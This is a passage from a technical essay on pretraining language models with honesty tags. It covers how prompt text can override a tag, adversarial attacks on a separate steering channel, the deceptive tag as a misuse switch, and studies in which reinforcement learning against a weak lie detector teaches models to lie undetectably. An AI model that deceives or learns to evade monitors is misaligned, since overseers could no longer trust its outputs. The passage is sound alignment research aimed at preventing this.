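| The shuffled-tag model does as well | Neither, because the tag's meaning isn't causing the improvement |
| The filtered model or the plain request does as well | Neither, and the developer can leave the tags out |
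| Only the tag with the word "honest" in it works | Neither, because the word itself is doing the work |

A single register entry is easier to learn than hundreds of patient records, so a preference for the register might only show that the model learned what was easier. The developer should run another version in which the model has to combine several documents to work out the register's verdict. The developer should also repeat the whole test at several model sizes, because a larger model will learn more from the records and more about how the labeller decides.

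## Running the model under the honest tag, and what overrides it

In a chat service, the developer's server would insert the honest tag each time it assembles the text that the model will continue.

### From a question to a tagged reply

Suppose a customer asks whether the knee tablets work. The procedure below is adapted from the one Korbak and colleagues used for their good and bad tags.

1. The server converts the question into tokens. Each tag is a single reserved token, which the conversion never produces from typed text. If the customer types "DECEPTIVE:", the model receives the ordinary tokens for that word, not the tag.
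2. The server puts the "unknown" tag in front of the question, because nobody has judged it, and the honest tag where the reply will begin.
3. The model gives every possible next token a probability. The server sets the probabilities of all tags except the honest one to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.
4. The server draws a token, adds it to the reply and goes back to step 3, until it draws the token that ends the reply.
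5. The server deletes any honest tags from the reply and sends it to the customer.

A developer who trained the model with scattered warning tokens could also use SafeBeam in step 4.

The list of banned tokens depends on how the tags appeared in training. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* assumes that every passage has an opening and a closing tag. The server must therefore also ban the closing tag until the document ends, or the model could close its good passage and continue outside it. Korbak and colleagues had no closing tags. For ordinary text, they banned both the good and bad tags, so a single good tag covered the whole text. For code, they banned only the bad tag, let the model write the good tag again before each line, and deleted the extra tags afterwards.

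For long replies, the server should repeat the tag as often as it appeared in training. If each long training document had a single tag copied onto every piece, repetition only matches the training format and keeps a tag in the model's context window. If the labeller judged each passage separately, each new tag also adds evidence about whether the text is honest.

Banning the deception tag doesn't stop the model from writing deceptive text. The labeller mistakenly tagged some deceptive documents as honest, so the model has learned to write a little deceptive text under the honest tag. A user can also elicit deceptive text by describing a deceptive writer in plain words, which no list of banned tokens prevents.

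Fiction needs an exception, since a customer may want a bedtime story. The server could use the fiction tag for such requests and print a "fiction" label above the reply. Without the label, a user could request a fake review "for a novel" and post it as real.

### How the preceding text outweighs a tag

As in the case of a user who leaves the tag out, an untagged model averages over the possible sources, weighted by its guess from the preceding text:

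$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i})=\sum_c p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)\,p(c\mid x_{<i})$$

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. A few Reddit-style sentences raise $p(\text{Reddit}\mid x_{<i})$, and the model continues in that style. Whoever writes the preceding text therefore controls the weights in the average. The idea that models infer a hidden property of the whole document comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which used it to explain how models learn a task from examples in a prompt.

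If the tag always stated the source correctly, the model could use $p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$ and wouldn't have to estimate anything. But an honest tag is sometimes wrong. Let $z$ be the true kind of text, honest or deceptive. Then the average comes back:

$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\text{honest tag})=\sum_z p(x_i\mid x_{<i},z)\,p(z\mid x_{<i},\text{honest tag})$$

This assumes the tag adds no information once $z$ is known. The tag changes the weights, and the preceding text can change them back.

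In the example, 2.3% of the statements that the labeller tags as honest are deceptive, so the odds that text with the honest tag is honest start at about 43 to 1. If each deceptive-looking sentence is three times as likely to appear in deceptive text as in honest text, and the sentences are independent, each one divides those odds by three.

| Deceptive-looking sentences so far | Odds of honest text, no tag | Odds of honest text, honest tag | Probability of honest text, honest tag |
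|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 43 | 98% |
| 1 | 3 | 14 | 93% |
| 2 | 1 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 35% |

The odds fall below even at the fourth sentence with the tag and at the third without it, so the tag delays the change by one sentence. The labeller gives the honest tag to 95% of honest statements and 20% of deceptive ones, so the tag multiplies the odds by $0.95/0.20=4.75$. Only $\log 4.75/\log 3\approx 1.4$ deceptive-looking sentences are needed to cancel this increase.

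A better labeller would help only somewhat. If it missed 2% of deceptive statements instead of 20%, the odds that the text is honest would start at about 430 to 1 and fall below even at the sixth deceptive-looking sentence. On a topic where half of the text tagged honest is deceptive, the odds start at even, and a single deceptive-looking sentence makes deception more likely than honesty.

### Where the calculation may fail

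Multiplying the evidence from each sentence is valid only if the sentences are independent. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) makes a similar assumption in its derivation by treating the examples in a prompt as separate random draws. Sentences in a sales pitch are not independent, so once a seller has called the tablets a miracle, repeating the claim adds little evidence.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence adds up in real models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers from a character with a trait such as psychopathy, then asked the model whether it would make a new statement. With more examples, the share of answers in character rose slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off. In the formula that fitted this pattern, the evidence from $N$ examples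 grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, more slowly than $N$. Its predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. With an invented value of $\alpha=0.5$, the chances in the example above would fall below even odds at the twelfth sentence instead of the fourth.

Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the trait. This shifted how many examples the abrupt change required, much as a tag shifts the starting odds in the table. Their models had never trained on tags, but the result makes it plausible that a tag would delay an override but not prevent it.

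The honest tag could be stronger than the table suggests because of how the labeller works. The deceptive documents that a text classifier misses will mostly be ones that look honest. Obviously deceptive sentences would therefore be rare in deceptive documents tagged honest, so each one would count for less than a factor of three. Subtler signs of deception that the model can detect but the labeller can't would keep their full effect.

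The behavior of real models also depends on things the calculation ignores. Multiplying ratios gives the same result in any order, but the models that Xie and colleagues trained were sensitive to the order of their examples. It also matters who wrote the sentences. If a customer pastes in a phishing email and asks whether it is genuine, a well-trained model should treat the email as somebody else's writing, because its training data included honest articles that quote fraudsters. But if the model's own reply opens with a lie, that lie is evidence about the writer of the next sentence, because the whole reply has the same writer.

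Text can override a tag even if it doesn't come from an attacker. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes deliberate attempts to persuade a model from material that builds up as the model reads or does research. An assistant that has read forty advertisements for the tablets has the same kind of problem as one whose user is trying to mislead it.

### A control channel that text cannot write to

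Castillo and colleagues tried to solve the problem by moving the control signals out of the text, where an ordinary tag is just another token alongside the user's words. In their main model, MANCELLE-3B, which has about three billion parameters, an encoder processes the control signals and a decoder predicts the text. The decoder reads the encoder's output through one-way connections called cross-attention, so nothing in the text can alter the encoder's representation of the signals.

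The signals also carry far more information than four honesty tags. The researchers took them from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognizable subject or kind of word. They started with 65,536 features of Google's Gemma 3 4B, removed the unclear ones and grouped similar ones, which left 844 units. They then ran the training text through Gemma in segments of about 256 of MANCELLE's tokens. For each segment, the encoder receives the units that are most active in the coming text and some that are absent from it. The number of each varies at random and averages around a dozen.

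This arrangement gives the model a strong incentive to use the channel, because the signals describe text it hasn't yet seen. To strengthen that incentive, the researchers cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments, about 63 million in all, and shuffled the continuations. An article about bees might continue with a passage about mortgages, but the signals would still correctly describe the mortgage passage. This splicing makes the preceding words a worse guide to what follows, so the signals help the model more.

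In a test with models of about 400 million parameters, splicing increased the steering effect by 12% at full strength, with no loss of fluency. Resistance to adversarial prompts was similar with and without splicing. The researchers suspect that none of these small models followed instructions well enough for the prompts to have much effect, so it is still unclear whether splicing helps models resist them.

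Labelling took 5–10% of the computing budget, and the labelled data filled 2.7 terabytes. The share was that low only because the researchers labelled 54 billion tokens and trained on them almost ten times. They estimate that labelling enough text to train without repeating any would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.

Without steering, the model predicts its own signals for the next segment from what it has written so far. To steer it, the developer mixes a target signal into these predictions, and at full strength the target replaces them. Castillo and colleagues obtained targets either by comparing example texts that contain a concept with texts that don't ("Conditioning") or by starting from a one-sentence description ("NL Steering").

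### How much steering survived attack

The researchers tested whether the model could express a concept while answering an unrelated question. When it was steered towards loans and mortgages and asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, it compared the price to the balance on a corporate loan. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, and separately for fluency and for answering the question. Without any attack, Conditioning averaged 1.31 for the concept. Instructions in the prompt averaged 1.19 with Qwen2.5 3B and 1.21 with SmolLM3 3B, which had both trained on at least 20 times as many tokens. These differences in concept score are within the noise, but both prompted models wrote much more fluently.

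The attacks added text to the user's request to keep the concept out of the reply while leaving the reply usable. One attack searched for effective wording by trial and error. In another, the researchers trained a separate model to write the added text. The strongest attack on the input used the steered model's parameters to optimize the input numerically, so it wasn't limited to real words.

The table compares these attacks only on concepts that the method expressed clearly before the attack. A concept counts as broken if its score fell by at least 0.5 while the reply stayed about as fluent.

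| Method and model | Score before and after the wording search | Share kept | Concepts broken by the trained attacker | Share kept against optimized input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, MANCELLE-3B | 1.33 → 1.23 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| NL Steering, MANCELLE-3B | 1.16 → 1.02 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Prompt, Qwen2.5 3B | 1.24 → 0.32 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| Prompt, SmolLM3 3B | 1.22 → 0.24 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |
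| Prompt after fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B | 1.66 → 1.41 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| List of attributes after fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B | 1.26 → 0.92 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |

The 26% and 19% results are the most striking but not the most informative for honesty tags. In those tests, the prompt included an instruction requesting the concept and a later one opposing it. A model that follows the later instruction is arguably behaving as its makers intended.

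The fine-tuned Pythia models are a better guide, because they had learned to obey a control placed in the text. The researchers trained them on the same 361,018 steered conversations as MANCELLE-3B. With the concept written into the prompt as an instruction, Pythia kept 85% of its score in the wording search and still expressed the concept more strongly afterwards than MANCELLE-3B did. The comparison favours Pythia, because its instructions took the same form in training and testing. Stronger attacks weakened its steering considerably. The trained attacker broke 21 of 47 concepts, and the optimized input left only a third of the score. So a control in the text can hold up well against moderate attacks, but the separate channel was much harder to defeat.

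A smaller experiment compared MANCELLE-400M, which has 412 million parameters, with an ordinary 399-million-parameter decoder trained on the same data. After each attack on the input, Conditioning still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the best method on the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. But no method on the ordinary model scored above about 0.9 even before the attacks, and both models kept a similar share of their original scores. The experiment shows that the channel steers more strongly, but provides less evidence about whether it resists attack better.

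Neither comparison included an ordinary decoder pretrained with the same signals written into the text as tags. Testing that model would show how much of the benefit comes from the separate channel and how much from training with control signals from the start. For honesty tags, this comparison matters most, because a developer can add tags to an existing design but would have to rebuild the model to add a channel.

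### What the channel costs, and who can still get past it

MANCELLE-3B scored somewhat lower than the fine-tuned Pythia on general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it scored 35.0%, compared with Pythia's 38.6%. Its average across six tests, adjusted for guessing, was 0.317, compared with 0.338. Castillo and colleagues describe the drop as minor and attribute it to the repeated training data.

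The matched comparison at 400 million parameters suggests a larger loss in performance. MANCELLE averaged 0.154, about 30% below the ordinary decoder's 0.221. Both models trained on the same documents, so repeated data can't easily explain the difference. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, MANCELLE scored 1.2% and the ordinary decoder scored 10.4%. The smaller MANCELLE used an earlier version of the control vocabulary, so the later version may lower scores less.

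The channel also fails against someone who can change the model's internal numbers. In one attack, the researchers altered vectors that MANCELLE adds inside 14 of its layers, and the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38, or 28% of its original value. In another, they subtracted the concept's direction from the activations. This removed up to 39% of the concept under Conditioning while the reply kept at least 80% of its fluency. The same attack removed about as much from ordinary steering methods. Both attacks require access to the running model, which a customer of a chat service doesn't have.

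### Whether it would work for honesty

The concepts that Castillo and colleagues name are topics and kinds of word, such as rental services, ecological interactions, database operations and proper nouns, and none concerns honesty. Their training data also discouraged the channel from affecting whether an answer is true. When they generated the steered conversations, they required any question with one correct answer to keep that answer, and they discarded the 14.6% of checkable replies that broke this rule. An honesty signal would instead have to change the answer whenever the model would otherwise lie.

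Strong control over topics also did not make the model's statements accurate. In one reply steered towards loans, the model stated that Kobe beef usually comes from Argentina, when it actually comes from Japan.

Labelling errors are a more basic obstacle. The signals in MANCELLE are derived from the text that follows them, so they are nearly always right. An honesty signal would come from a labeller that makes mistakes. If 2.3% of the text marked honest is deceptive, the odds that marked text is honest start at 43 to 1, and deceptive-looking sentences lower them at the same rate whether the mark is in the text or in a separate channel. A separate channel prevents users from changing the signal, but the model can still learn that the signal is sometimes wrong.

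Splicing might help with this, and it works with ordinary tags too. Suppose the preceding text is so deceptive that the same document would certainly continue deceptively. If training spliced 15% of the boundaries and 90% of all text is honest, the next passage has a 13.5% chance of being honest. If that passage is judged separately from the rest, an honest tag on it multiplies the odds by 4.75 and raises the chance to about 43%. Without splicing, the chance would stay near zero, however often the server repeated the tag. Castillo and colleagues spliced their documents at random, but a developer could choose cuts where honest text follows deceptive text.

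Describing a concept's absence in words made NL Steering express the concept more strongly, but inverting the concept's signal steered away from it. A developer with this kind of channel should therefore invert the signal for deception instead of writing a description such as "contains no deception".

### The deceptive tag as a switch

Readers of the 2023 proposal warned that a tag for bad behaviour lets anyone with the model's parameters turn that behaviour on. LAION, an organization that publishes open datasets and models, has trained a model that can be controlled in a similar way. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* describes how LAION's model acts as a helpful chatbot or a very unhelpful one depending on the labels before the text, even though LAION had not trained it on any examples of chatbots.

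A deceptive tag makes a model imitate people who were trying to be believed, which is more useful to a fraudster than asking an untagged model to lie. The usual reply is that untagged models can deceive too, but the example in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* would fool nobody. Asked for a lie about the location of the Eiffel Tower, ChatGPT described the tower in Antarctica.

Anyone with a model's parameters can fine-tune it to lie, as researchers who study lie detection have repeatedly done. For a published model, the tag therefore saves an attacker some examples and computation, but it probably doesn't provide an ability the attacker couldn't otherwise get.

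For a model that stays on the developer's servers, accidents are the bigger concern. A bug that inserted the wrong tag could make every reply deceptive, and the replies would look sincere. An error this small would not make an untagged model deceptive. The server should therefore check that the honest tag is in place before running the model, and the copy of the model that serves customers should not contain the deceptive tag.

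How well the switch works depends on what other text has the same tag. In the forum thread *Have you tested the AI’s outputs when run in bad mode*, a reader asked about running the 2023 models in their bad mode and was told that only about the safest 5% of sentences had the good tag. The other 95%, most of it harmless, had the bad tag, so the output in bad mode was not always bad.

A developer could weaken the switch on purpose in the same way. With the example labeller, 64% of the text under the deceptive tag is actually deceptive. If the developer instead gave the honest tag to the safest 30% of statements and one broad tag to everything else, at most 14% of the text under the broad tag would be deceptive. Prompting the model with that tag would produce something like average web text. But the model would lose most of its labelled examples of deception, which are a main reason for tagging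 such text instead of deleting it, and the developer could no longer use the deceptive tag as an alarm.

Removing a precise switch after training is harder. Deleting the tag's token leaves the behaviour in the other parameters, so someone could look for another input that triggers it. A participant in the same thread suggested blocking the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the bad tag. When Castillo and colleagues subtracted such directions for topics, much of the topic survived unless the text became incoherent. Blocking would therefore probably weaken a deception switch without eliminating it. A developer who intends to publish the parameters should decide before pretraining whether to include a deceptive tag.

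## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after tagged pretraining

Post-training changes the same parameters that hold the tag's meaning, so it can wear the honest tag away without anyone attacking it.

### How a tag wears away

Ordinary post-training conversations have no tags, so they do nothing to preserve the tags' effect. The developer can miss the loss of that effect because the model's answers may stay correct. Suppose that after pretraining the model assigns Canberra a 97% probability of being Australia's capital under the honest tag and 30% under the unreliable tag, and that after fine-tuning it assigns 95% under both. It still names the right capital, but the tag no longer has any effect and won't help with questions that fine-tuning didn't cover. The developer can detect this by measuring the difference between the model's predictions under the two tags, using the same held-out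 documents throughout post-training. The remedy is to keep some tagged text in the post-training data.

Putting the honest tag before every training reply keeps the tag in use but can change its meaning. If a tenth of those replies flatter the user, the model learns that flattery goes with the tag. To check for this, the developer can use the model to compute which tag best fits a given text, as Keskar and colleagues did with their control codes. If blunt, honest reviews start to fit the "unknown" tag better than the honest one, the honest tag's meaning has changed. The developer should then apply the original labelling rules to the training replies and add honest replies that are blunt or badly written.

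Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because it can teach the model to deceive under the honest tag. This happens if raters prefer a confident falsehood to "I don't know" and the model writes both under that tag. Developers can detect the problem by checking whether honesty falls as reward rises, using questions with known answers that they must keep out of training. One remedy is to use the "unknown" tag for tasks where raters can't check honesty. Deception learned under that tag might still spread to the honest tag, since traits passed between modes in Anthropic's honesty study. Another remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from an honest reference model.

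### Evidence that early training lasts

No published run has used honesty tags, so the best evidence comes from models that learned other behaviour in pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, the model judged the document by a written list of values, called a constitution. A special marker token came before each comment, somewhat like a tag. The comments made up only about 0.55% of the training text.

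The researchers trained models with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some models got the comments from the start, some only in the final cooldown, some in both stages and some not at all. The researchers then trained every model on the same 300,000 conversations, with replies written in the style of the comments.

The test closest to honesty used moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The model with comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model with late comments. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the ordinary model ranked learning and creativity highest. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the two differences on the dilemmas were only about 2 and 4 points, so a small trial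 of honesty tags could miss a benefit that appears at larger scale.

Using the marker in post-training instead of an ordinary chat label had a small effect. The gain on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training replies resembled the comments. A developer may therefore get little benefit from putting the honest tag before replies that look nothing like the honest text in pretraining.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the effects last through further training by fine-tuning the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of the models got worse at the dilemmas and at following the constitution, but those with early comments kept their lead. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training brought it back to about 2% and reversed most of the other losses. This is good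 evidence for keeping tagged text in later training data, although the added examples were conversations, not pretraining documents. The researchers measured the models' choices from the probabilities given to each option and did not test reinforcement learning.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result for models with 6.9 billion parameters. All the models had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on extra documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model pretrained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better after it. Post-training might similarly undo some of the harm from deceptive text.

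Some benefits of early training appear only after further fine-tuning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text, in some runs mixed with music data, then trained them all on music data and finally on chemistry. Right after the music stage, all the models predicted music data about equally well, but after the chemistry stage, the models with early exposure had forgotten less of it. A developer who compares tagged and untagged models right after post-training could therefore wrongly conclude that early tagging made no difference.

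The researchers also tried using each piece of music data only once, in either pretraining or post-training. Saving it all for post-training gave the best immediate result, but the models retained more when some of it was used in pretraining. For honesty tags, this favours using some of the tagged conversations in pretraining and keeping the rest for post-training.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) tested early exposure at a larger scale. They pretrained models with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of them from a specialized collection of 300 million tokens, repeated as needed. They then fine-tuned these models and ordinary ones on the same collection until the test loss stopped falling. Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The differences are small, but on music the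 model with early exposure matched the ordinary model's best result after 1.75 times less pretraining.

Mixing 10% or 20% general web text into the fine-tuning data did not close the gap. This doesn't contradict the chemistry test by Minder and colleagues, where replay worked, because they replayed examples of the behaviour they wanted to keep. General web text can help a model retain general knowledge, but it can't replace early training on the specialised subject.

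Baek and colleagues also found that when the special collection had only 30 million tokens, adding it during the last 20 billion tokens of training worked better than repeating it from the start, because too much repetition led the model to memorize it. This matters for confessions and other scarce text with reliable labels. But these experiments, like those of Feng and colleagues, mainly measured how well models predict text, and a model can get better at that without becoming more honest.

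### Evidence that it fades

The strongest contrary evidence comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which includes the reinforcement learning that the positive studies left out. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the *Alignment Pretraining* documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and used neither set for a third. They then trained all three with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

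The copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. However, the two kinds of document led to similar scores on most of the chat tests, including one that used real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to produce deceptive replies. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

The rewards had more effect than the documents, but they didn't make the models behave worse, since scores on nearly all the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could likewise change a model's behaviour so much that a tag adds nothing.

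OpenAI added only about 340 million tokens, after ordinary pretraining and without tags, so the result is better evidence about late additions than about tagging from the start. Findings on late additions conflict even without reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues found that late comments didn't help with the dilemmas, while in *Alignment Pretraining*, documents added in the last 1% of training did almost as well as documents added throughout (15% misaligned choices against 13%). None of these studies combined early exposure with reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap because some laboratories now use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

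Some properties of a pretrained model may also survive fine-tuning better than others. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports how well models' confidence matched their performance before and after fine-tuning, across nine mixtures of pretraining data. For one-billion-parameter models, the correlation between the two stages was 0.54 on commonsense questions but −0.40 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With only nine mixtures, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence that fine-tuning reverses the differences between mixtures.

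Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. Reinforcement learning can also improve behaviour by itself. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, which persisted under adversarial pressure. The main danger to an honest tag is therefore a reward that favours deception.

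### The tagged model as a reference

A KL penalty can limit how far such a reward changes the model. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference model and $\pi$ the model in training. For a prompt $x$, reinforcement learning looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the reply $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

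$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so training multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reward. If every deceptive reply earns $A$ more than every honest one, and the reference model deceives with probability $p_0$, the trained model deceives with probability $p$, where

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times e^{A/\beta}$$

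If a reference model deceives 2% of the time (odds of 1 to 49) and $A=1$, training at $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the trained model deceives 13% of the time. At $\beta=0.2$, the factor is about 148, and the trained model deceives 75% of the time.

| Reference model deceives | Trained model, $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |
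| 2% | 5% | 13% | 75% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |

A stronger penalty keeps the model more honest but also limits how much it learns from other rewards. Suppose the reference model solves a certain kind of problem 2% of the time, and a solution earns a reward 1 higher than a failure. At $\beta=1$ the trained model solves only 5% of these problems, because the same formula applies to solving problems and to deceiving. Making the reference model more honest reduces deception while letting the trained model learn just as much from other rewards. At $\beta=0.5$, lowering the reference model's deception rate from 2% to 0.1% lowers the trained model's rate from 13% to 0.7%. This is the main argument for using a tagged model as the reference.

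### Training against a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when the reward favours undetected lies. They used DolusChat, the collection of paired truthful and dishonest replies. In one example, a faulty filter has let an app show unsuitable material to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

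The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5% of the examples with their correct labels.
2. They ran the detector on the remaining examples and simulated raters who like lies unless the detector exposes them. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the replies the raters preferred, which gave the reference model.
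4. They trained the model further with one of two methods. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training reinforces those that a reward model scores highest. In DPO, the model learns from the existing pairs and writes nothing new during training.

GPT-4o then judged how often the finished model deceived, and agreed with human judges 91% of the time. The starting model had deceived in 22% of its replies.

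Under GRPO, how often the model lied depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the model deceived in more than 85% of its replies, and almost all of these lies got past the detector. In one run, the model lied 93% of the time with a detector that caught 57% of lies, compared with 8% in a run where the detector caught 95%.

DPO was much safer than GRPO. Its deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracies and rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, because a model that tries several replies gets direct feedback on which ones fool the detector. A better reward model made GRPO riskier, since it learned more easily which lies the detector missed.

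The KL penalty, $\beta$, mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a $\beta$ below 0.05 led to undetected deception in about 90% of replies, while raising $\beta$ reduced deception towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, $\beta$ mattered much less, and under DPO it had no significant effect.

The 90% result doesn't fit the formula for the best policy. Suppose the reference model lies 2% of the time and the detector misses a tenth of those lies. At $\beta=0.1$, the study's usual setting, an undetected lie's reward advantage of 1 multiplies its odds by about 22,000, and the best policy lies 98% of the time. The study's models stayed mostly honest, probably because the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to learn what they had in common. The formula assumes that training finds every behavior the reward favors, and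 a more capable training process might get closer to that.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, methods with little exploration, a strong penalty tied to an honest reference model, and a separate monitor kept out of training. The 90% detection rate may be hard to reach. Their detector was used on the same kind of data it was trained on, and every lie contradicted something in the prompt. Three detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did little better than chance on models trained to lie.

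### A reference that is honest only under a tag

The reference model in this experiment started from a chat model that its developer had already trained to be honest. A tagged model would be honest only with the tag, so the developer must insert the tag every time the software computes the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model deceives 2.3% of the time with the tag and 10% without it, as in the earlier labelling example. At $\beta=0.5$ and a reward advantage of 1 for deception, the trained model deceives 15% of the time if those computations include the tag and 45% if a bug leaves it out.

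The tag also has to work on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. In the earlier calculation of how text outweighs a tag, two deceptive-looking sentences raised the chance of a deceptive continuation to about 17%. If the reference model deceives at that rate, the trained model would deceive about 60% of the time. The penalty is therefore weakest where the prompt already encourages deception, such as when a company tells the model to sell its tablets. An average over all prompts would hide this, so the developer should measure the reference model's honesty separately for each kind of prompt.

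Labelling errors put some deceptive text under the honest tag. This is mostly text that fooled the labeller, and much of it would probably fool raters too. Among lies, the reference model would then give the most probability to the kinds that raters are most likely to reward.

One advantage of a frozen reference model is that the tag's effect on it can't weaken during reinforcement learning. But developers usually fine-tune the reference model on conversations before freezing it, and the effect may weaken then. Tagged text therefore belongs in that earlier fine-tuning, followed by a check that the tags still have different effects.

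Repeating Cundy and Gleave's experiment with a tagged model would be a good test of the idea. A developer could use a detector that catches about 70% of lies and train at several values of $\beta$, with and without the honest tag on the reference model. If both setups produce equally deceptive models, the tag adds nothing to the penalty's effect on deception.
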